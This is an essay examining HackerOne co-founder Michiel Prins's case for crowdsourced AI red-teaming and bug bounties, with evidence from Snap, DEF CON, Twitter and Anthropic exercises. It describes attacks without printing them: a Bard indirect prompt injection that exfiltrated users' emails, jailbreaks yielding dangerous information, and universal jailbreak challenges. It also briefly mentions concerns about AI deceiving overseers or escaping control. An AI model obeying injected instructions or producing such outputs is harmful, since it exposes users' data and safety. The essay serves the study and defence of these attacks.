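# Michiel Prins's case for crowdsourced red-teaming and bug bounties for AI systems

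## What does Michiel Prins argue, and where has he argued it?

Michiel Prins argues that organisations building or deploying AI systems should pay a large and varied group of outsiders to find the faults their own staff overlook, as many software companies already do. Prins is a Dutch security specialist and one of the four founders of HackerOne, a San Francisco company that connects organisations with outside researchers who look for weaknesses in their software. He previously co-founded a penetration-testing firm, which companies hired to break into their systems and report how it was done. According to his official HackerOne biography (*Michiel Prins*), that firm's clients included Twitter, Facebook and Airbnb, and he is now HackerOne's senior director of product management.

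Prins's model is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report within stated rules. In ordinary software, the flaw is usually a vulnerability, a weakness an attacker can exploit. A researcher who finds one reports it privately. The organisation, or a platform such as HackerOne on its behalf, then checks whether the report is valid, new and serious, a step called triage. If it is, the organisation pays the researcher and starts fixing the flaw. Most programmes also ask for coordinated disclosure, which means the researcher publishes nothing until the people who can fix the flaw have had time to act.

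AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military exercises in which red stood for the enemy. The term spread to computer security and from there to AI. Much AI red-teaming consists of writing prompts that get a chatbot past its restrictions, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing than to a break-in. CSET also warns that red-teaming is only one phase of testing and doesn't guarantee that a model is safe or secure. In crowdsourced red-teaming, the version HackerOne sells, a group of outside researchers does the work, usually for pay. The group may be selected or open to all.

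Prins came to this view through ordinary software. In 2011 he and a friend, Jobert Abma, looked for vulnerabilities in the systems of 100 technology companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, and found some in every one. When they alerted the companies' executives, about a third ignored them, another third thanked them curtly but never fixed anything, and the rest hurried to make repairs, according to a New York Times article of June 2015 reprinted by Innovation Toronto. Two outsiders had found flaws that well-staffed companies had missed, but most of the companies didn't act on the warnings. Facebook was already trying to remedy this problem with a bug bounty. Alex Rice, who ran product security there, had helped start it in 2011 and recruited a fifth of his team through it, as Fortune (2015) reported. Rice also met Prins and Abma through the bounty, and in 2012 the three founded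 HackerOne with Merijn Terheggen.

### His statements on AI, 2023 to 2026

Prins has made few direct statements about testing AI models. Most of them appear on his company's pages alongside statements by colleagues and marketing staff, so correct attribution matters.

Prins began making his case in the summer of 2023, when companies were rapidly adding chatbots to their products. At a HackerOne roundtable on 27 July, he said that organisations using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, seemed to have forgotten the old lesson to "treat user input as dangerous" (Crouse, *HackerOne*, a report for the news site TechRepublic). In *Generative AI and Security*, which he wrote alone that same summer, he made two predictions. The first was that attackers would benefit more from AI than defenders, in the short term and possibly permanently. The second was that there would be far more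 to attack, because people with a weak grasp of code would ship software that AI had written for them, and businesses would rush out AI features without thinking through how they could be abused. He wrote that most people, especially optimists, find it hard to see the risks of a new technology, and that hackers are useful because they look for them. He cited blockchain as the previous example.

The post also advertised a talk on the subject at Black Hat, a large annual security conference, on 10 August. Prins gave a Black Hat presentation that year with Joseph Thacker, a professional hacker. In *The Hacker Perspective on Generative AI and Cybersecurity*, Prins later summarised it as a list of business risks: preventable breaches, lost revenue and reputation, compliance costs, weaker competitiveness and poorer returns on development. These are reasons to worry about AI, but they don't by themselves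 justify crowdsourced testing. That post carries his name but consists largely of quotations from other hackers. Its closing pitch for HackerOne contains one part of the later argument, that even the most sophisticated security programmes don't catch every vulnerability.

Prins's fullest treatment of AI models is *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, which he wrote with Rice and Dane Sherrets, an architect of HackerOne's AI services. They wrote it soon after President Biden's executive order of autumn 2023 called on AI developers to red-team their systems. The three argued that bug bounties had proved effective for security vulnerabilities but that "AI safety requires a new approach", so they changed how testers are chosen, how long the exercise lasts and how testers are paid. The playbook's boldest claim, that crowdsourcing is the best way to secure AI, comes from Josh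 Donlan, a HackerOne engineer quoted in it, not from Prins.

In December 2023, Prins gave a forecast to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech, which published it in *HackerOne* (2023). Speaking for himself about generative AI, he argued that the "creative, adversarial, and community-minded approach" of ethical hackers, HackerOne's name for outside researchers, gives them an advantage in understanding new kinds of security problem. He added that HackerOne's work with leading AI companies had already proved these hackers' value, but he gave no figures or examples.

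In February 2024, when HackerOne announced an AI assistant for its customers and an expansion of its red-teaming business, Prins said that AI deployments could not succeed without human input and that red-teaming applies human creativity to them (HackerOne, 2024). In HackerOne's September release, *Nearly Half of Security Professionals Agree GenAI Is One of...* (2024), he named Anthropic, Adobe and Snap as companies that trust the research community for "expert third-party perspective on their AI deployments". The same release reported a survey of 500 security professionals, 68% of whom picked an "external and unbiased" review as the most effective way to find AI safety and security issues. This gives some support to outside testing, but not to crowdsourcing in particular, since a hired consultancy is also external.

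The podcast Enterprise Security Weekly (2025) released an interview with Prins on 26 January 2025. The programme's description, which also appears in SC Media's *AI Red Teaming Comes to Bug Bounties*, presents bounty platforms as a natural choice for companies struggling to test generative models at scale and describes the work as unlike anything bug hunters have done before.

From then on, most of what Prins published concerned hackbots, HackerOne's word for AI assistants and agents that look for vulnerabilities. These pieces are about software in general, but they contain his clearest reasoning. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, published in February 2025, Prins wrote that security leaders run bounties because they believe in several layers of defence, and that only the foolish would rely on "a single silver bot". That summer he reviewed the hackbots' first months in *What We've Learned from 5 Months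 of Hackbot Activity*, again under his name alone. His own company, HackerOne, then interviewed him for *Hacking in the Age of AI*. Asked why a customer should not simply buy a hackbot and drop the bounty, Prins replied, "No single tool, human or automated, can uncover every vulnerability." He said that relying on one bot is like hiring one penetration tester and calling the job done.

By then Prins was also having to defend the quality of crowdsourced reports. In TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, he acknowledged a rise in plausible but false reports written by language models. In May 2026, he said in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* that preserving the quality of reports becomes critical as AI makes them easier to automate.

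### What HackerOne means by safety and by security

Prins also spoke directly about AI systems in a webinar on 25 June 2025, advertised in SecurityBuzz's *Is Your AI Deployment Risky?* (2025), with Leonard Tang, co-founder of Haize Labs, which makes automated tests for AI. HackerOne's recap, *Is Your AI Deployment a Risk Waiting to Happen?*, credits both speakers with a three-part scheme in which AI security protects the system from the outside world, AI safety protects the outside world from the system, and reliability means that the system behaves as expected. The recap's example of a reliability failure is the Air Canada chatbot, whose invented answer led to a ruling against the airline. The wording of the definitions is the recap's, but HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, also credits Prins in *AI Security vs. AI Safety* with describing the distinction well in a webinar.

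HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives an example of each. The safety example is Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which invited researchers to try to make its image generator produce violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. Such a picture counted as a flaw even if nobody had broken into anything. The security example is Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Google had just given Bard access to users' email and documents. Thacker and two other hackers saw that Bard would also read material from strangers, who could hide instructions in it that Bard would follow as though they came from the user. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. Within 24 hours of the feature's launch, they had an attack that could send a victim's emails to somebody else, and Google paid them $20,000 for the report.

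The same kind of fault can be a safety issue or a security issue. Sprague lists the disclosure of sensitive information under safety, but the Bard attack, which also disclosed sensitive information, counts as security because an attacker caused it. The distinction depends more on whom the test protects than on what the system outputs.

HackerOne uses "safety" much more narrowly than AI researchers do, to cover outputs such as bomb-making instructions, abuse and bias. AI safety researchers are often also concerned that a capable system might pursue aims its developers never intended, deceive the people overseeing it, or slip out of their control, with consequences that could be catastrophic. Prins's published case does not address these dangers, and it does not automatically extend to them. An outsider can demonstrate a harmful output by submitting the prompt and the reply, but a tendency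 to deceive may be detectable only over long tasks, or only by someone with access to the model's training and inner workings.

### The argument, reconstructed

Prins makes his case in pieces, across posts written for different occasions. The reconstruction below has four steps, with a note on where he stated each.

1. No single tester, whether a person, a team or a program, finds every flaw. Prins said this of software in general, in the 2025 interview with his own company. On AI systems there is only the webinar recap, in which both speakers advise that there is no silver bullet for AI risk. The recap's further remark that in-house teams "can't always keep up" is HackerOne's.

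2. People with different backgrounds find different flaws. He stated this about AI models jointly: Rice and colleagues call a diverse team the backbone of an effective assessment, and say that the best results came from mixing curious people, people of varied experience and people skilled at prompting. Alone, and about software, Prins praised researchers "from surprising backgrounds" who find flaws in well-defended systems.

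3. Payment for results attracts such people and directs their effort. About software, Prins advised companies to set their bounties so that they reward what matters most to the business. About AI models, the joint playbook amends the premise, recommending a fixed fee for taking part as well as rewards for results.

4. A paid crowd therefore adds findings that a fixed team would miss. In the 2025 interview, again about software, Prins said that exposure to many perspectives is how a company surfaces "the vulnerabilities others miss". His nearest equivalent for AI is the September 2024 statement on third-party perspective, which says that well-known customers trust outside researchers and leaves open what those researchers found.

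The argument Prins has made in his own name is thus mainly about software. It applies to AI only if AI systems fail in ways that the same sort of crowd is good at finding. In the webinar, Tang gave a reason to think they do, which is that slightly different inputs can produce wildly different outputs. If that is right, no team can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and people who think and phrase things differently should find different failures. Prins said in the webinar that every new model, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or connected tool introduces new risk, so testing has to be continuous, and a standing offer suits that better than a yearly audit. One objection to extending the argument to AI is that a software vulnerability usually has a definite cause that a developer can find and fix, while the harmfulness of a picture or a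 paragraph is partly a matter of judgement and depends on what the product is for. Rice and colleagues concede part of this when they say that AI safety needs a new approach.

The first two steps also don't establish the fourth. If no tester finds everything and different people find different things, then more and different testers will find more, but a company could get them by hiring more widely or bringing in a consultancy. Only the third step favours a bounty, on the ground that an open offer reaches people no recruiter would have thought of and pays mainly for what they find. For AI models, that step rests on the playbook's claim that its mixed form of payment "has proven most effective", which is given without a comparison. Prins's conclusion is modest, though, because he wants the crowd in addition to other defences, and a developer could keep its internal team.

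### His commercial interest

Prins co-founded HackerOne, which makes its money from the practice he recommends, and he manages its products. His first post on generative AI ends with three HackerOne services that readers might buy, and in *Beyond the Noise* he moves from the problem of low-quality reports to a list of things that "no other platform" combines. The AI red-teaming business grew 200% from one quarter to the next, according to the September 2024 release. For 2025 HackerOne counted 1,121 customer programmes that invited tests of AI, 270% more than the year before. The webinar's advice, to pair creative humans with automated testing, matched the products of the two speakers' companies. The recommendation has stayed the same while the reasons for it have changed. In 2023 the argument was that customers needed a bounty because generative AI was new and poorly understood, and by 2025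 it was that a bounty was one of the best ways to benefit from hackbots.

This commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not refute the argument, and it matters more for some premises than for others. People with nothing to sell would also agree that no single tester finds everything. The claim that a particular mix of testers and payments works best, however, rests on exercises that HackerOne ran, counted and chose to publicise. In Prins's favour, he and Abma had shown what outsiders could find at 100 companies before HackerOne existed, although penetration testers also sell an outside view. Better evidence would be a count of the flaws that outsiders found and the internal team had missed, preferably from someone with no stake in the sale.

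## How is a software bug bounty adapted to test an AI system?

A software bug bounty begins with a published scope listing the websites and programs that outside researchers may test, the kinds of vulnerability the company pays for and the methods it forbids. During triage, somebody follows the steps in a researcher's report to see whether they trigger the vulnerability again. The payment usually depends on how much damage an attacker could have done. After engineers change the code, they check that the same steps now fail.

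Companies and researchers took about three decades to develop these practices, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues recount in *FLARE-AI* (2026). The paper cites research showing that outside disclosure made software companies release patches much sooner. US law now requires civilian agencies to have a policy for receiving reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

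AI developers can borrow the sequence and most of the etiquette of software bug bounties, but the assumption that a vulnerability is either present or absent fits AI systems less well. A language model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and Longpre and colleagues note that such a system has no distinct exploited and unexploited states.

### From scope to disclosure

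The first difficulty is scope, meaning which flaws a company accepts reports about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies that addressed AI mostly accepted flaws that resemble an ordinary break-in, such as unauthorised access to data. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases, but jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) were in scope in only 27%, and hallucinations (invented facts) in 17%.

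A company can keep the rules of a software bounty by paying only for AI flaws that fit them. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider a flaw outside its list if the flaw leads directly to harm and discrete steps would fix it. OpenAI handles some of the excluded flaws in private campaigns. For its bounty on biological risks, it chooses researchers from those who apply and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

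An AI report also needs different details, because the same model may run on a chat website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and where the researcher was, since laws differ. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the group's survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Users often can't see which version they are using, and the developer may change it before anyone reads the report. A researcher may also commit a crime by keeping or submitting evidence of some flaws, such as sexual images of children produced by an image generator. Few of the reporting systems gave any guidance on this.

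The fix is also less definite than for a software bug. A developer whose model gives harmful answers can retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, or warn users, but a reworded request may still produce them.

### The playbook's changes

In the HackerOne playbook that Prins wrote with Rice and Sherrets, the standing offer of a bug bounty becomes something closer to a short project. They recommend a team of 15 to 25 testers with varied backgrounds, experience and skills. They consider collaboration more important here than in ordinary security testing, and say that a team of this size still brings in perspectives from around the world.

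Rice and colleagues found that tests of 15 to 60 days work best for assessing specific aspects of safety, and they give the speed of change in AI as the reason. That reason could equally support testing without an end date, which Prins argued for in his 2025 webinar. Their playbook also allows for continuous testing, which a handful of customers had chosen and which they say pairs well with an existing bug bounty.

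Before the work starts, the customer and HackerOne agree on context and scope. A software researcher can often begin with no inside knowledge, as a real attacker would, but Rice and colleagues say that AI testers need to know what the product is for, where it will run, what protections it has and what its limits are. Sherrets gives the example of an image generator on a social network and a medical chatbot, which can do harm in quite different ways.

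Most of the exercises are private because the findings are sensitive. Rice and colleagues cite one exception, a public contest in 2021 in which researchers looked for bias in Twitter's image-cropping software. The playbook doesn't explain why testers should get a fixed fee as well as rewards for results. A plausible reason is that a pure bounty would pay nothing to a tester who spent a week failing to get past a filter, even though the tester would have learned something useful about it. Testers may have to look at offensive or disturbing material, so they must be adults who have explicitly agreed to do so, and the organisers offer mental-health support and encourage breaks.

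These changes make a bounty much more like a consultancy, because a small selected team works in private and is paid partly for its time. The openness that Prins's argument relies on remains mainly in the pool of hackers that the company draws on. When the playbook appeared, more than 750 active hackers on HackerOne's platform specialised in testing AI, and over 90 of them had taken part in an exercise.

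### Snap's image generator

Snap applied these rules in an exercise to test its first text-to-image features before release. The underlying models already had protections, but Snap wanted more testing because of who uses Snapchat. According to HackerOne, Snap's safety team had identified eight categories of harmful image, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders.

A category like "violence" is too vague to put a price on, so Snap used its content guidelines to write descriptions of particular pictures and offered a bounty for each. It took the idea from capture-the-flag contests, in which security researchers compete to find specified items. Each description had to be detailed enough for a reviewer to decide whether a picture matched it, and the list had to cover everything Snap was worried about. Snap and HackerOne adjusted the bounties during the exercise to keep researchers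 engaged. Once somebody had produced a picture, Snap took that target off the list so that researchers would work on the others.

The 21 researchers came from around the world, because what counts as harmful imagery varies between cultures. Snap wanted people who enjoy breaking things and keep trying, and it did not require machine learning expertise. HackerOne vetted candidates, checked that they were adults and surveyed them on how much offensive content they could tolerate. Its platform blurred harmful pictures until a viewer asked to see them. Ilana Arbisser, Snap's technical lead for AI safety, was surprised that many researchers who knew little about AI still got past the filters.

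Choosing a winner was harder than in software, where the first valid report usually earns the bounty. Five researchers might submit five different pictures that all arguably match the same description. Snap reviewed every picture and paid the bounty for the most realistic one, with bonuses for other data that it fed back to its model. Realism is a sensible standard if the worry is how much a picture might disturb a child, but it is subjective, and the company paying the bounty judges it.

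Sherrets explained that reviewers could not rely on repeating the steps in a report, because a generative model gives a different answer each time. If a prompt produces a prohibited picture once in 20 attempts, a reviewer who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing something else and, by the rules of software triage, would reject a genuine finding. Snap judged the submitted picture instead. A picture proves that the generator can produce such a thing, but can't be used to estimate how often it will. Arbisser accepts this limit in HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership*, where she says that red-teaming shows Snap "what's possible, not necessarily what's likely".

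The first round had more than 100 targets and the second had ten. Snap offered higher bounties in the second round because it knew those targets would be much harder, and only four of the 21 researchers hit any. HackerOne's account gives no tally for the first round, and the targets changed between rounds, so we can't tell from the results whether Snap's filters had improved. The second round does show how much can depend on who is in the team, because without those four people Snap would have concluded that its filters had withstood all ten targets.

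Snap added prompts from the exercise to a dataset it uses to test the safety of its models, so it can repeat the test without hiring the researchers again. Arbisser expects that automation will take over more of this work as each area becomes familiar, but that people will still be needed for new areas. Snap says its red-teaming of image models with HackerOne has taken more than 2,500 hours.

### Judging a flaw at DEF CON

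Snap could list the pictures it didn't want, but listing unwanted outputs is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for almost anything. In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, tried using the developer's claims as the standard. They invited attendees to test OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. Contestants had to find behaviour that contradicted the model card or that the card should have mentioned. The card described what the system was meant to do and how well it did it. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), whose team judged the entries, write in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, for which the organisers paid $7,400.

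Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. He started by trying to jailbreak the model, as he would with any new one, and got it to give dangerous information it should have withheld. He earned his first bounty after the judges asked him to improve the report and he added some statistics. On the second day he found a new, more demanding tier, which required hundreds of samples showing that the model misbehaved at a statistically significant rate. In his account for CSET, he admits that he didn't understand how a "flaw" differed from a "vulnerability" until he spoke to an organiser and realised he was supposed to attack the model card.

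The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer doesn't contradict that. If the model refuses exactly 95% of these questions, and each answer is independent of the others, somebody who asks 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answered. To prove the card wrong, a contestant has to show a failure rate above 5%. But people looking for failures don't ask a typical sample of questions, so the organisers could reasonably dispute the rate they find. Shea-Blymyer wonders whether a refusal rate of 90% for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card.

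His winning entry avoided this dispute by finding a use the card didn't mention. He showed that the model would give legal advice that could be wrong and would make up legal documents. He first submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded, and the judges asked for 20. The organisers then added a warning to the card that the model is no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues report that another document had already ruled out legal advice, but contestants hadn't seen it. Whether this behaviour was a flaw depended partly on which document the judges consulted.

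The judges also had to revise the rules during the contest. They rejected most reports at the first stage, usually because the contestant had shown one example of a known kind of failure. To keep contestants from getting discouraged, they introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single example and kept $500 for a systematic failure. Contestants then began submitting many jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying the $50 for them. They also began requiring English because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. This made judging easier but gave up one of the advantages of a varied crowd.

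Better statistics would have settled only some of the arguments, because whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country. Some reports needed a lawyer or another specialist to assess them. The judges also found that the contest's setup had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. A report could therefore expose a fault in the connection between the two models rather than in either model. The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, so contestants could not submit the model's failures and hide its successes.

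The immediate remedy was to add a warning to the model card. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes harm less likely among responsible users, and they expected the reports to improve later versions of both models. The warning did not stop the model from giving legal advice to people who never read the card.

### Reporting without an invitation

Snap and the DEF CON organisers had invited their testers, but people who find a flaw on their own often don't know where to report it, or whether the developer will punish them for looking. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and many co-authors addressed this in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises their proposals. They want a standard flaw report, with rules that require researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly.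 They ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or ban their accounts. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports between developers and keep a public record of flaws and efforts to fix them.

The coordination centre is the most ambitious of these ideas. It addresses the way flaws in AI, unlike those in most software, often transfer between models with similar training data or designs. In a talk on the proposal, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre gives the example of a jailbreak that works on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longpre says that people who find such a flaw currently email one company, which leaves the others exposed, or post it on social media, which also tells attackers, or keep quiet.

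HackerOne co-authored the proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Sherrets and Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, called for disclosure by default, legal protection for researchers and bounties for AI flaws. Prins did not sign the post. Disclosure by default is hard to reconcile with the playbook, under which most exercises are private. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. HackerOne suggests that other social media companies could reuse Snap's list of targets, but that would share only the targets, not the successful prompts.

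In 2026 Longpre and colleagues released a working version of the standard report, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, two of them from HackerOne. It requires six answers and asks further questions only where they are relevant. A researcher can send the same report to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. The group has not yet measured whether this leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also acknowledges that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers, and FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

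Safe harbour has advanced further, at least on paper. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. Cohen told the news site CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced standard terms to fill the gap. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support researchers if a third party pursues them. The exemptions might prevent account bans, though the announcement doesn't mention them. Under HackerOne's accompanying guidance, which cites the 2025 paper, a company should not decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith,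 and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

Customers have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI, whereas its older one for software is on by default in new programmes. The AI safe harbour covers only systems that the customer owns or controls, so a business that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can't make promises on that developer's behalf. It also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can adopt it and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks. The announcement named no adopters. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside research more tightly. OpenAI commissions work from a network of red-teamers it selects. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, which may not protect somebody looking for biased or harmful answers.

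## Is there evidence that outsiders find what internal teams miss?

In ordinary software, outside researchers report different vulnerabilities than a company's own staff do. There is less evidence for AI systems, and it comes mostly from a few contests and some totals published by HackerOne. No published study appears to have compared a crowd with an internal team on the same AI system and with the same budget. Prins's argument depends on three benefits of a crowd (diversity, scale and incentives), and the evidence is better for some than for others.

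The benefit of adding testers depends on how different they are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each tester independently has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of five testers finds it is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). With twenty testers the chance rises to about 64%, and with forty to about 87%. But if all the testers share a blind spot, perhaps because none of them reads the language in which the flaw appears, their chance is zero, and adding a hundred more people like them doesn't raise it. Real teams fall somewhere in between, so the size of an internal team is a poor guide to what it will miss unless we also know how alike its members are.

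### Diversity

The closest comparison of outsiders with staff comes from web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than 31,000 valid security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, by who sent them. Outsiders sent 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports. For both browsers, outsiders' reports differed significantly from staff's in severity, type of weakness and the part of the browser affected. Chromium's staff most often reported code that used memory outside its allotted range, whereas outsiders most often reported code that used memory it had already released. Outsiders also sent more of the reports rated critical.

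Staff might still have found the same vulnerabilities if they had looked in the same places. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50% of internal reports. Atefi and colleagues also could not match the two groups' budgets. Their stronger evidence is that a second person independently reported only 4% to 12% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the browser and version. Quick repairs explain some of this, since nobody can rediscover a fixed vulnerability, but a company that ignores an outsider's report can't count on somebody else sending the same one.

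Outsiders have blind spots too. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often appeared relatively rarely in their reports. However, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited Firefox vulnerabilities, too few for a firm conclusion.

For AI, the most informative case is the 2021 contest over Twitter's image-cropping software, because Twitter had already published what its own staff knew. The software chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that it favoured his white face over a Black colleague's, and other users began running their own tests. Twitter's staff investigated for four months and found that the software tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter published these results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). According to Tech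 Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, considered the work "pretty limited in scope", partly because it reduced race to Black and white.

Twitter (2021) then invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for harms "beyond what we identified ourselves". The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August. Most entries arrived on the last night, which left the team less than 48 hours to read and grade them. Twitter paid five prizes totalling $7,000 (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021). Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize for showing that the software preferred faces that were young, slim and light-skinned. Other winners found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs, preferred emojis with lighter skin and was more likely to show English text than Arabic in memes.

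In one week, for $7,000 in prizes, outsiders found biases involving age, body shape, disability and script that Twitter's staff had not found in a four-month internal study. The contestants had a head start because Twitter had given them its code and earlier analysis, and the staff might have found the same biases if they had asked broader questions. But failing to ask those questions is the kind of blind spot that Prins's argument predicts.

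The contest's rules also limited what a diverse crowd could contribute, because Twitter gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on harms to small groups, such as trans people, even though these groups may suffer the worst harms. The organisers partly made up for this by adding honourable mentions for important findings that scored too low to win.

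### Scale

A larger crowd finds more bugs in ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. Rewarded discoveries rose in proportion to the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many discoveries.

In the illustration above, each extra tester adds less than the one before because there is only one flaw to find. Large software systems have many flaws, so newcomers can keep finding more. But the relationship doesn't prove that recruiting people causes the extra discoveries. A famous company with a lot of faulty software may attract more researchers and also give them more to find. Maillart and colleagues also worked from records of rewards, which probably leave out people who searched and found nothing.

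Their results for individual researchers support Prins more directly. Each researcher found a limited number of vulnerabilities in any one programme, and the chance of finding another fell faster than the reward for it rose, so researchers had good reason to switch programmes. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined. Maillart and colleagues concluded that companies should keep recruiting new people instead of trying to get more out of those who have already done well. A fixed internal team would presumably reach the same limit, although its members can also learn things about the system that no outsider knows.

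HackerOne's AI exercises also produced many findings early. In one that Rice and colleagues describe, 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks, an average of about six a day after the first day. In February 2024, HackerOne announced that more than 200 hackers had submitted over 1,200 safety and security vulnerabilities in AI systems since January and earned more than $230,000 in bounties, or roughly $190 per submission.

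The low price per report may partly reflect submissions that earned nothing. HackerOne described the 1,200 reports as "submitted", whereas Rice and colleagues described their 100 as "valid". Any rejected reports among the 1,200 would raise the average cost of the rest. The $230,000 also covers only bounties, not HackerOne's own charges or the time customers' staff spent dealing with reports.

Neither total shows how serious the findings were, so a mildly rude answer could count as much as a leak of private data. HackerOne also didn't say how it treated duplicate reports, which can be common. In the browser data, 15% of Chromium reports and 21% of Firefox reports repeated an earlier one. Most importantly for Prins's argument, HackerOne didn't say how many of the flaws its customers' own staff already knew about. The totals show that outsiders can produce a lot of findings quickly, but not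 whether internal teams had missed them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an invitation-only bounty to test a prototype of safeguards based on a written list of what its AI model, Claude, may and may not discuss. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

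Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. Its partner HackerOne says in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the purpose was to validate the new safeguards against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne counted 339 researchers and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for jailbreaks that were universal, nearly universal or effective in combination with others.

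The public crowd was nearly twice as large and succeeded where the invited one had failed. This fits the argument for scale, but Anthropic had also changed the test, so we can't attribute the result to size alone. Sprague, in *Rethinking Risk in the Age of AI*, claims that the challenge "proved the value of outside-in testing to validate safety claims". It did show that one clean result is weak evidence of safety. However, the invited participants were also outsiders, so comparing the two tests doesn't show what Anthropic's staff would have missed.

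The definition of success also affected the first result. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had counted only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. If Anthropic had paid for partial success, the same 3,000 hours might have produced several findings instead of none.

Anthropic has kept paying for this kind of testing. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of Anthropic's safeguards, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later Anthropic document lists a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks alongside automated detection and outside firms that watch forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks. By May 2026 Anthropic (2026) had also moved ordinary vulnerability reports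 to a bug bounty on HackerOne. The company presumably thinks the reports are worth the money, and it follows Prins's recommendation to use them as one defence among several.

### Incentives

Higher rewards have little effect on the number of reports a company receives. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed HackerOne's records of public and private programmes from 2014 to 2020. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so raising bounties by 10% would bring only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, and the pair present this as good news for small companies, which can attract researchers without paying much. They suggest that many hackers want experience or a reputation, or simply want to help.

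That finding weakens the idea that money is what draws a crowd, but the study couldn't account for how serious each vulnerability was, so Sridhar and Ng say they probably underestimated the effect of rewards. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners care least about bounty size and that the best hackers, who have more choice, care more.

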